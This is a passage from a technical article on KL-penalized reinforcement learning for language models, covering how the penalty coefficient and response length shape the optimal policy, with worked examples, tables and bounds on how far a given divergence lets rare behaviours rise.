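As $\beta$ goes to infinity, every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ goes to 1, so the tilted distribution approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ goes to 0, any difference in reward eventually outweighs any fixed difference in reference probability. If some responses attain the highest reward, the tilted distribution concentrates on them and keeps their relative probabilities under the reference model.

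| $\beta$ | A | BC | BD | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.060 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.341 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.887 | 2.308 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.999 | 2.986 |
| limit 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.996 |

The limit as $\beta \to 0$ differs from removing the penalty, which makes every policy that writes only top-reward responses equally good. Any positive $\beta$, however small, favors those with lower KL divergence from the base model.

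### Rewards of 0 and 1

Let $p$ be the reference model's success rate on a prompt, meaning the probability that its response earns a reward of 1. Then $Z = 1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}$, and the optimal policy's success rate $\mu$ satisfies

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The penalty coefficient thus fixes the factor by which training should multiply the odds of success. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.39, which raises a success rate from 5% to 28%, or from 50% to 88%. For a target success rate of 90%, Dymetman calculates a coefficient of 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A base model already at 90% needs no training. The effect of a given $\beta$ on the success rate therefore depends on the model and, within one training run, on the difficulty of the prompt.

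All successful responses get the same factor, and so do all failures. The relative probabilities within each group do not change, so the whole divergence comes from the change in the success rate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mu \log \frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu) \log \frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

As $\beta$ goes to 0, $\mu$ goes to 1 and the optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on success, which is the distribution produced by sampling responses from the reference model and discarding the failures. Its KL from the reference model is $-\log p$, or 3.00 nats at a success rate of 5%, regardless of response length.

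Other policies also succeed every time, but they cost more. If $q$ is any policy that writes only successful responses, and $\pi_1$ is the reference model conditioned on success, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = p\, \pi_1(y \mid x)$ for every response that $q$ can write, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_1) - \log p.$$

A policy that always gives the same correct response $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ from the reference model, which can be much larger than $-\log p$ if the reference model can produce many different correct responses.

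### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a likelihood and rescaled. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence about which responses are desirable, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They set $\beta = 1$ and assume that rewards are never positive, so $e^{r(y)}$ is at most 1 and can serve as the probability $P(O \mid y)$ of an event $O$. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then $O$ is the event that the text is inoffensive, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution conditioned on that event.

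Other rewards with an upper bound fit this form after a shift, because subtracting a constant leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. In the three-response example, subtracting 1 from every reward and keeping $\beta = 0.5$ gives a likelihood of 1 for BD and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for the other two. A filter that accepts BD every time and the others 13.5% of the time accepts 17.9% of the base model's responses. Of those accepted, 28.0% are BD, the same share as under $\pi^*$.

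Training adjusts a network to approximate the posterior instead of running this filter. Statisticians call this variational inference. When rewards are never positive and $\beta = 1$, $\log Z$ is the log-probability of the evidence, and the regularized objective is a lower bound on it, with a gap of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

In Korbak and colleagues' view, this separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it, which reinforcement learning combines. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of matching a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method succeeds because it matches the target, rather than because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward alone makes the text degenerate, while other methods that match a distribution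 without maximizing reward work well. The algebra can't settle which explanation is right, because it shows that the two descriptions of the regularized objective are equivalent.

The reading also matters for predicting how a trained model will behave. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text and ask how to use it safely by conditioning it on suitable observations. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition the model, alongside prompting, but are uncertain whether prediction is the best framework for models trained on human feedback.

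### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Training may stop far from the optimum $\pi^*$, and a trained policy is a posterior only to the extent that training reaches that optimum. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts and $\beta = 0.04$. The reward multiplies the odds of success by $e^{25} \approx 7 \times 10^{10}$, so the optimal policy solves the problem more than 99.99% of the time. But only about one in 16,000 groups of 64 responses contains a success, and a group in which every response fails has no difference in reward to learn from. The optimal policy for such a problem is therefore almost no help in predicting the policy that training will produce.

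Dymetman gives another reason. With a 0/1 reward and a very small $\beta$, the next-token formula multiplies a token's reference probability by the reference model's success rate after the token divided by its success rate before the token. A network that follows the formula exactly has to represent these success rates at every prefix, which may be too hard, whereas memorizing one correct response is easy.

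A small $\beta$ can then favour a policy that concentrates on the memorized response over a more varied, slightly less accurate one. Dymetman compares two policies on a toy problem with five responses, three of them correct. One succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its successes almost as the reference model does. The other succeeds 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of its probability. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the concentrated policy scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

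He also trained a small model on sequences of three tokens, with a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens matched. The model could see only the previous token, so it could not represent the conditioned reference model. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Gradient ascent collapsed for small $\beta$ even when the model could represent the optimum, although starting from a solution for a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem. These toy models show that a policy can improve the regularized objective and still end far from the posterior, but Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction.

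Korbak and colleagues' framework accommodates this objection because they distinguish failing to approximate the target from choosing the target badly. The objection limits what one can infer about a trained model from the formula for $\pi^*$.

**The reward is usually not a likelihood.** Exponentiating a reward produces a positive weight, but that weight need not be the probability of any event. A reward model like the one Ziegler and colleagues trained comes close, because its exponentiated scores predict a labeller's relative odds of picking each text. At $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution is therefore the distribution of texts that such a labeller would pick from a very large pool of reference samples.

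With $\beta = 0.1$, each unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The optimal policy is then the posterior after ten independent judgements that all agree, but all ten come from one reward model, so its errors are also counted ten times. Bayes' rule does not determine how many times to count the reward, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. The Bayesian reading fits best when the reward is an exact 0/1 check and $\beta$ is small, because the posterior is then approximately the reference model conditioned on success.

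**Conditioning fails when the environment is random.** In the version of the example where a tool writes the second token, choosing D with probability 0.1, the policy chooses only between A and B. Tilting the distribution of whole transcripts by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the same posterior as before, in which B has probability 0.621 and D follows it with probability 0.451. The policy cannot match this posterior because it cannot make the tool write D more often.

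The policy's actual optimum uses the ordinary average over the tool's outputs. B is then worth 0.1 instead of its soft value of 0.247, so the best probability for B is 0.550, and the score is 0.052. A policy that copied the posterior's 0.621 would score 0.047, less than the untrained model's 0.050. The soft value is therefore correct for tokens that the policy writes, but tokens that a random environment writes require an ordinary average. This problem doesn't arise when the model writes the whole response, or when the transcript so far determines the tool's output.

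### When the optimum itself has little diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states in a corollary that the regularized optimum gives every action a positive probability if the reference model does, and so cannot collapse. This is true only formally, because a positive probability can still be too small to matter.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, measure the optimum's diversity by comparing two responses. $Z$ cancels in their ratio:

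$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the better one $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a common setting, this ratio is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. A learned reward model rarely gives two good responses the same score, so with a small $\beta$ the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one response.

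When responses differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which one dominates. In one example, two good regions of the response space have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The optimal policy favours the region with the higher reference probability when $\beta$ is above 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the region with the higher reward when $\beta$ is below that. In simulated training runs, the favoured region changed between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$, as predicted.

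When two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the formula is zero, so their ratio is the same as under the reference model at every $\beta$. If both BC and BD were correct in the three-response example, lowering $\beta$ would make both more likely relative to A, but BC would remain nine times as likely as BD. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that a forward-KL penalty also preserves the ratio of equally rewarded responses, although it has a different optimum.

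This last result explains why training doesn't bring out rare correct answers. "Collapse" overstates the effect, because the optimum is as varied among correct responses as the reference model was. Dymetman cites experiments in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, below that of the base model. These experiments help motivate this literature, but the result can't explain them. At the exact optimum for a 0/1 reward, the success rate on every trained prompt is at least the base model's, so pass@$k$ cannot fall on those prompts. If it does fall there, training either missed this optimum or had a different optimum, for example because it used no KL penalty.

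*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives a common alternative explanation, attributing the loss of diversity to the reverse KL, which it describes as mode-seeking, meaning that it favours a few peaks of the target over covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting restrictive distributions, such as a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks under either direction of the KL. Whether the mode-seeking explanation applies to language models therefore depends on how flexible they are in practice. Dymetman's toy model shows that it does apply if the network cannot represent the target or the optimizer cannot find it.

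If the target itself is the problem, one can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues pick an anchor, the correct response $z$ with the highest reference probability in the batch, and replace the reward of every sufficiently good response $y$ with

$$r(x,z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The added term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for $z$. With BC and BD both correct and $\beta = 0.5$, BD gets an extra reward of $0.5 \log 9 \approx 1.10$, and the optimal policy gives BC and BD a probability of 0.465 each. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this change improved quality and diversity in language models and models that generate molecules. The method depends on the threshold for a good response, because it also raises the probability of rare responses that pass by exploiting an error in the reward.

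## Calculations on response length: how the total penalty and its effect change

The formula for the tilted distribution contains a response's reward and its reference probability, but not its length. A fixed $\beta$ therefore sets how strongly departures from the reference model are penalized over a whole response, although the program computes the penalty token by token. The effect on a single token depends on how many tokens the response has and on whether the program divides anything by that number. The calculations in this section are original, except where a source is named.

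### A budget for the response and a budget for each token

The objective subtracts $\beta$ for every nat of sequence-level KL, so one unit of reward offsets the penalty on $1/\beta$ nats. With $\beta = 0.04$, that is 25 nats, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000.

For the optimal policy the trade has an exact form. The earlier identity for $J(\pi)$ implies that $\pi^*$ outscores the reference model by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The same difference in score is the gain in expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Equating the two gives

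$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\right].$$

In the three-response example, the expected reward rises by 0.230, which equals 0.5 × (0.283 + 0.177). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's KL from the reference model can't exceed $1/\beta$ nats at any response length.

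Suppose the per-token KL between the policy and the reference model is a constant $\delta$ nats. By the chain rule, the total KL for a response of $T$ tokens is $T\delta$. The table's second and third columns hold the per-token KL fixed at 0.01 nats, and the last two hold the total fixed at 25 nats.

| Length in tokens | Total KL at 0.01 nats per token | Penalty on that total at $\beta = 0.04$ | Per-token KL if the total is 25 nats | How far that moves a 50–50 choice |
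|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | to 95–5 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | to 66–34 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.005 | to 55–45 |

At 50 tokens, the penalty for a drift of 0.01 nats per token is 2% of the reward for a correct answer. At 5,000 tokens it is twice that reward, so the policy would score below the untrained model even if it solved every problem. Per-token KL is therefore of little use for judging the penalty without the response length. Keeping per-token KL constant as responses grow, for instance by lowering $\beta$, lets the total KL grow in proportion to length.

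*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) sets the total KL for $m$ tokens to $m\delta$, so it grows with length. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy is again an exponential tilt of the reference model. Each pair of successive tokens receives its own reward, so the total reward grows with the KL budget. If a response instead receives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the bound above implies that the optimal policy can reach a total KL of $T\delta$ only if $\beta$ is at most $1/(T\delta)$, which is 0.02 for 5,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each.

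### Whether real drift is spread out or concentrated

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that drift is uniform across tokens. The optimal policy changes a token's probability only as far as the token changes the soft value, so it matches the reference model at any prefix where every next token has the same soft value. For a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time, the optimal policy's total KL approaches 3.00 nats as $\beta$ goes to 0. That averages 0.06 nats per token over 50 tokens and 0.0006 over 5,000, but hardly any tokens have a KL close to the average.

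Measurements consistently show that the drift is concentrated. The model that *Sparse but Critical* found almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions was fine-tuned with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty, so the penalty can't be what makes the changes sparse. Supervised fine-tuning of the same original model produced larger differences at many more positions, throughout the response. In a smaller model trained with DAPO, the gap between the most-changed positions and the rest widened during training.

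The Qwen team also tested whether the few changed positions matter. They generated answers with the original model, but drew the next token from the fine-tuned model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. The original model solved about 8% of the AIME 2024 competition problems. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised this above 25%, the accuracy of the version fine-tuned with a recipe called SimpleRL. Conversely, putting 29 of the original model's tokens into the SimpleRL version's responses lowered its accuracy to the original model's level. In a test on the DAPO version, replacing tokens at random positions improved accuracy only slowly.

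The stronger DAPO version needed more changes, 280 tokens or 7.8% of a response, to go from 8% to over 44%. These counts and percentages imply average lengths of very roughly 1,000 tokens for SimpleRL and 3,600 for DAPO, so the version with longer responses had more decisive positions. But the two versions also differ in training method and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from length.

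The team's Jensen–Shannon figures don't give the total KL in nats, and small differences can add up. If 83% of 3,600 positions each had a KL of 0.001 nats, they would contribute about 3 nats, which is what the optimal policy needs to go from 5% success to near certainty. *Sparse but Critical* bounds this accumulation for a mixed model that copies a target model wherever the per-token KL exceeds $\varepsilon$. The mixed model can still differ from the target by as much as $\varepsilon$ times the mean number of remaining positions. According to the paper, the actual difference is typically much smaller than the bound, but the bound grows with length.

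For a fixed total KL, length is less of a constraint than it appears from the table if the changes are concentrated in a few tokens. Turning a 50–50 choice into a certain one adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so a total of 25 nats allows 36 such changes, however long the response is.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that the summed penalty itself causes harmful concentration. It studies training without known answers, where a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the sampled answers. One of its lemmas states that the penalty favours changing the final answer while leaving the reasoning unchanged, because every changed position adds to the total.

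The lemma's proof counts positions, but the penalty also depends on how large each change is. Suppose the reference model chooses between two lines of reasoning with equal probability. The first leads to the majority answer 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A policy that keeps the reasoning and always writes the majority answer has a KL of $0.5\log(1/0.9) + 0.5\log(1/0.1) \approx 1.20$ nats. Conditioning the reference model on the majority answer changes both the reasoning and the answer. The resulting policy chooses the first line of reasoning 90% of the time and has a KL of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. With the k3 formula that the lemma uses, the penalties are 0.70 and 0.51, so the order is the same.

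The lemma could still describe what happens in training. In this example, the policy lowers the total penalty by choosing reasoning that makes the later change smaller, but a gradient that leaves out later tokens gives it no credit for that reduction.

### Summing the penalty and averaging it

Programs differ in how they combine the per-token penalties with the reward, and this changes the optimal policy when responses vary in length. For example, a base model might have four possible answers to a problem, each with probability 0.25. Two are correct and two are wrong, and each pair has one 50-token answer and one 500-token answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.04.

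With the summed penalty, both correct answers get the same factor $e^{25}$, so the optimal policy gives each a probability of 0.5, regardless of length.

Now divide only the penalty by the length. The policy maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{T(y)} \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

subject to its probabilities summing to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

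$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{T(y)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right] = \lambda,$$

and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{T(y)\,(r(x,y) - \lambda)}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

We choose $\lambda$ so that these probabilities sum to one. The objective is concave, so these probabilities maximize it whenever such a $\lambda$ exists.

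The length now multiplies the reward in the exponent. At $\beta = 0.04$, a response whose reward is 0.001 above $\lambda$ becomes 1.3 times as likely if it has 50 tokens and about 99,000 times as likely if it has 500. If its reward is 0.001 below $\lambda$, its probability falls by a factor of about 10 at 50 tokens and more than 700,000 at 500. In the example with four answers, where $\lambda$ is just under 1, the optimal policy gives the long correct answer a probability of 88% and the short one 12%, although both have the same reward and are equally likely under the base model.

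The averaged penalty favours longer responses even when every response earns the same reward. If a base model stops with probability 0.01 at every token, its mean length is 100. With equal rewards, the optimum under the summed penalty is the base model itself, but under the averaged penalty the formula gives a mean length of 270, whatever the value of $\beta$.

This happens because the average of $\frac{1}{T}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is not a divergence and can be negative. When the policy makes a short response less likely and a long one more likely, the short response's negative log-ratio is divided by a smaller $T$ than the long response's positive one, so it lowers the average penalty more than the long response raises it.

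### The case for averaging

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) argues explicitly for averaging only the penalty. It trains small models to answer questions in several languages from English documents, using a stronger teacher model as the reference instead of the starting model. It argues that a summed penalty has an effective strength of $\beta L$ for a response of $L$ tokens, which can push the model toward shorter outputs. Averaging would decouple the penalty from length and let one $\beta$ work across datasets, models and decoding settings.

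The first part is correct if the drift per token is constant, as in the table above, but that doesn't mean the sum favours short responses at the optimum. Two responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio under the tilted distribution, whatever their lengths, because equal rewards give no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The argument is stronger when the reference is a teacher that a small student cannot match. If the student can't get below 0.01 nats per token, each extra token adds to the penalty, and stopping early avoids that increase.

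The second part is subject to the incentive derived above, but its penalty is computed differently. The formula uses the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, while *Distill Where the Student Goes* defines its penalty as the average of exact per-token KLs. According to its appendix, the two are not interchangeable when length varies. The exact version is never negative, so the reference model is still optimal when rewards do not differ.

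When rewards differ, the exact version can favour length even more. Suppose the first token decides which of the four answers the model will write, and both models assign the same probabilities to every token after that. The penalty on a response is then $\beta$ times the first token's KL, divided by the length of the answer. For the same first-token KL, the 500-token answer has a tenth of the 50-token answer's penalty, and the optimal policy writes the 500-token answer more than 99.99% of the time. The objective therefore still depends on length after averaging, because the same change to a token adds less to the penalty in a longer response.

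The paper's training step doesn't create this incentive because it differentiates the penalty directly and leaves out the term that would make lightly penalized responses more likely, an omission acknowledged in the appendix. The remaining effect is a weaker pull toward the teacher at each token of a longer response. The reward also includes a bounded length penalty against runaway outputs, so the lengths in these runs would be poor evidence about averaging in any case. The main ablations remove the teacher or one of the rewards, and values from 0.002 to 0.02 worked best in the sweep over $\beta$, but neither experiment isolates the choice between a sum and an average.

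The appendix shows that the sequence-level total is at most the maximum length times the expected per-token average, so the bound loosens in proportion to the length allowed. With a cap of 5,000 tokens and an average of 0.01 nats, the bound is 50 nats.

*Limite 1B* (2026) makes a similar argument for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio as an implied reward. According to the report, if the log-ratios are summed over tokens, the gap in implied reward between two responses of different lengths partly reflects length instead of quality. It therefore averages the log-ratios over tokens and sets $\beta = 5$, which for a 500-token response corresponds to a coefficient of 0.01 on the sum.

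Standard DPO gets its implied reward by solving the tilted distribution for $r$, so the sum of the per-token log-ratios is the correct quantity. If the reward is the mean instead, solving for the policy puts $T$ in the exponent, as in the averaged formula. Using the mean prevents a small, uniform drift from producing a large implied reward on a long response, but the same difference in quality then implies a much larger change in probability when the responses are long.

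### Dividing the reward and the penalty together

GRPO, as introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, divides both the reward term and the penalty by the response's length. One unit of reward still offsets $1/\beta$ nats of KL within a response, but a 500-token response has a tenth of the weight of a 50-token one.

If one takes the divided quantity literally as the objective, the policy maximizes the average of $\frac{1}{T}\left[r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$. The same derivation as before gives

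$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda T(y)}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

This is the tilted distribution with an extra factor that depends on length. In the example with four answers, nearly all the probability goes to the short correct one, which earns the most reward per token. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, so that correct answers earn 0 and wrong ones earn −1, the long correct answer gets 88% of the probability instead. Under the summed penalty, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the distribution.

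GRPO avoids this arbitrariness by subtracting the group's mean reward. Assume that the penalty is in the reward, the groups are large, and there is no clipping. Let $R(y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the reward net of the penalty and $b$ its mean under the policy. Up to a common scale, each response enters the update with weight $(R(y) - b)/T(y)$. The policy stops changing once this weight is the same number $k$ for every response, since raising all probabilities equally is impossible. Then $R(y) = b + kT(y)$. Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives $b = b + k\,\mathbb{E}[T]$, so $k$ must be 0. The net reward is therefore the same for all responses, which is true only of the tilted distribution, so dividing by length does not change the final policy.

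| Quantity that the policy maximizes | Optimal policy | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ | 50% | 50% |
| $r - \frac{\beta}{T}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{T(r-\lambda)/\beta - 1}$ | 12% | 88% |
| $\frac{1}{T}\left[r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r-\lambda T)/\beta - 1}$ | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
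| The same, with the mean net reward subtracted | $\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ | 50% | 50% |

The last row describes where training would end if it could reach any distribution. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss, where the end point also depends on the estimator, and real training stops before reaching it. Dividing by response length does matter during training. An advantage of −0.5 gives each token a weight of −0.01 in a 50-token wrong answer but only −0.001 in a 500-token one, so training discourages each token of the long wrong answer less. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits the work on Dr. GRPO, a later variant, with finding and removing GRPO's bias toward longer responses.

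DAPO divides instead by the total number of tokens in the group. This scales every response in the group by the same factor, so their relative weights are the same as with plain sums. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) compared the two normalizations outside ordinary autoregressive generation. Dividing by each response's length did slightly worse, while dividing by the group's total gave fewer loss spikes and faster convergence. The paper attributes the stability to smaller KL spikes. These results come from a different kind of training and may not carry over.

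### Rewards that rise with length

So far length has had no reward of its own. Learned reward models can favour longer text, as the one in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did. Suppose the reward rises by $c$ for each token, so that $r(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + cT(y)$. With the summed penalty, the tilted distribution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_0(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{cT(y)/\beta}.$$

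Each additional token multiplies a response's weight by $e^{c/\beta}$. If $r_0$ is the same for all responses, this factor changes only the length distribution, and responses of equal length keep their relative probabilities.

Take the base model that stops with probability 0.01 at each token, and let $c = 0.0002$, or 0.02 of reward per 100 tokens. With $\beta = 0.04$, the factor per token is $e^{0.005}$. The chance of continuing rises from 0.99 to $0.99\,e^{0.005} \approx 0.99496$, so the chance of stopping falls to about 0.00504 and the mean length rises from 100 to about 198 tokens. The KL is

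$$197.5 \times 0.005 + \log\frac{0.00504}{0.01} \approx 0.30 \text{ nats}.$$

The extra length earns 0.020 of reward for a penalty of 0.012.

| $\beta$, with $c = 0.0002$ | $c/\beta$ | Mean length | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.0025 | 133 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 198 | 0.30 |
| 0.025 | 0.008 | 488 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | about 19,900 | 193 |
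| below 0.0199 | above 0.01005 | no optimum | |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.02 multiplies the mean length by 100. There is no optimum once $0.99\,e^{c/\beta}$ reaches 1, which happens at $c/\beta = -\log 0.99 \approx 0.01005$. Beyond that point, the weights grow with length faster than the base model's probabilities shrink, so $Z$ is infinite and longer responses can always raise a policy's score. The earlier guarantee that $Z$ is finite doesn't apply here because it requires an upper bound on the reward, and $cT$ has none.

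Capping response length restores an optimal policy, but that policy may often produce responses that reach the cap. With $\beta = 0.016$ and a cap of 1,000 tokens, 21% of the optimal policy's responses reach the cap, compared with 0.004% of the base model's.

Moderate growth in length adds little KL divergence because the policy only has to change its stopping probabilities slightly. If the base model has a small constant chance of stopping at each token, lowering that chance to multiply the mean length by $m$ adds about $m - 1 - \log m$ nats. Doubling the mean length adds 0.31 nats from any starting length, so a KL penalty by itself gives little protection against the length growth seen in later experiments. The critical value of $c/\beta$ is close to one divided by the mean length, or about 0.0002 for a base model that averages 5,000 tokens. With $\beta = 0.04$, a reward that rises by only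 0.000008 per token would then be enough to remove the optimum.

Averaging the penalty over the response removes even that limit. The exponent in the averaged formula becomes $T(r_0 + cT - \lambda)/\beta - 1$, which contains $cT^2/\beta$. For any positive $c$, this term eventually outweighs the effect of the base model's constant chance of stopping, so there is no optimum at any $\beta$, and only the cap on length limits the policy.

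## Bounds on what a given total divergence allows

Over a long response, small differences at each token can add up to a total KL of tens of nats. This total limits how often the policy can produce any given kind of response, and the limit depends on how rarely the reference model produces it.

### The cost of making a rare event common

Take any set $S$ of responses, such as all responses that insult the user. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model's response falls in $S$, and $p$ the probability that the policy's does. One can describe a response by first stating whether it is in $S$ and then stating which response it is. Applying the chain rule to these two steps gives

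$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\,K_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{out}},$$

where $K_{\text{in}}$ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over the responses in $S$, and $K_{\text{out}}$ is the same for the responses outside it. Neither can be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

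A policy meets this two-outcome bound with equality if and only if it keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within each group, as the optimal policy for a 0/1 reward does.

Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one half requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats, and making the event certain requires at least 13.8. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token can move a 50–50 choice at one token only to about 60–40, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. That is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

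| Total KL | Highest probability of an event that was 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 39% |

Raising the probability of a rare event from $q$ to $p$ requires a divergence of roughly $p \log(1/q)$, so the protection grows only with the logarithm of $1/q$. Making the event a million times rarer roughly halves the probability that a policy can give it. The table shows upper limits, and a training run may stay far below them.

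The bound applies to each prompt separately, but the objective averages the KL over prompts. An average of 1 nat can come from 100 nats on 1% of the prompts and none on the rest. The KL on an unusual prompt can therefore be large even when the average is low.

### Pinsker's inequality

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL:

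$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, implies that no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points at a total divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats, which a sequence reaches after 100 tokens at 0.02 nats per token, the bound is 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information at or above 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, stays below 1 at every finite KL, but at 10 nats it allows a total variation of 0.99998.

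The two-outcome bound is still useful here because it accounts for the event's starting probability. With a total divergence of 2 nats, a one-in-a-million event can rise to a probability of at most 18%.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found a similar limit in their study of diversity, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure diversity by the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are identical, or more generally by the pair's expected similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a pair of responses has twice the KL of a single one, Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in this measure between a model and its target by the square root of the single-response KL. At 1 nat the bound reaches 1, the largest possible difference, so it is no longer informative. At a fixed average per-token KL, the bound grows with the square root of the response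 length, and they conclude that it isn't quantitatively informative for their experiment on computer programs, where responses can be hundreds of tokens long. Their KL averages over the target's responses instead of the trained model's, but Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

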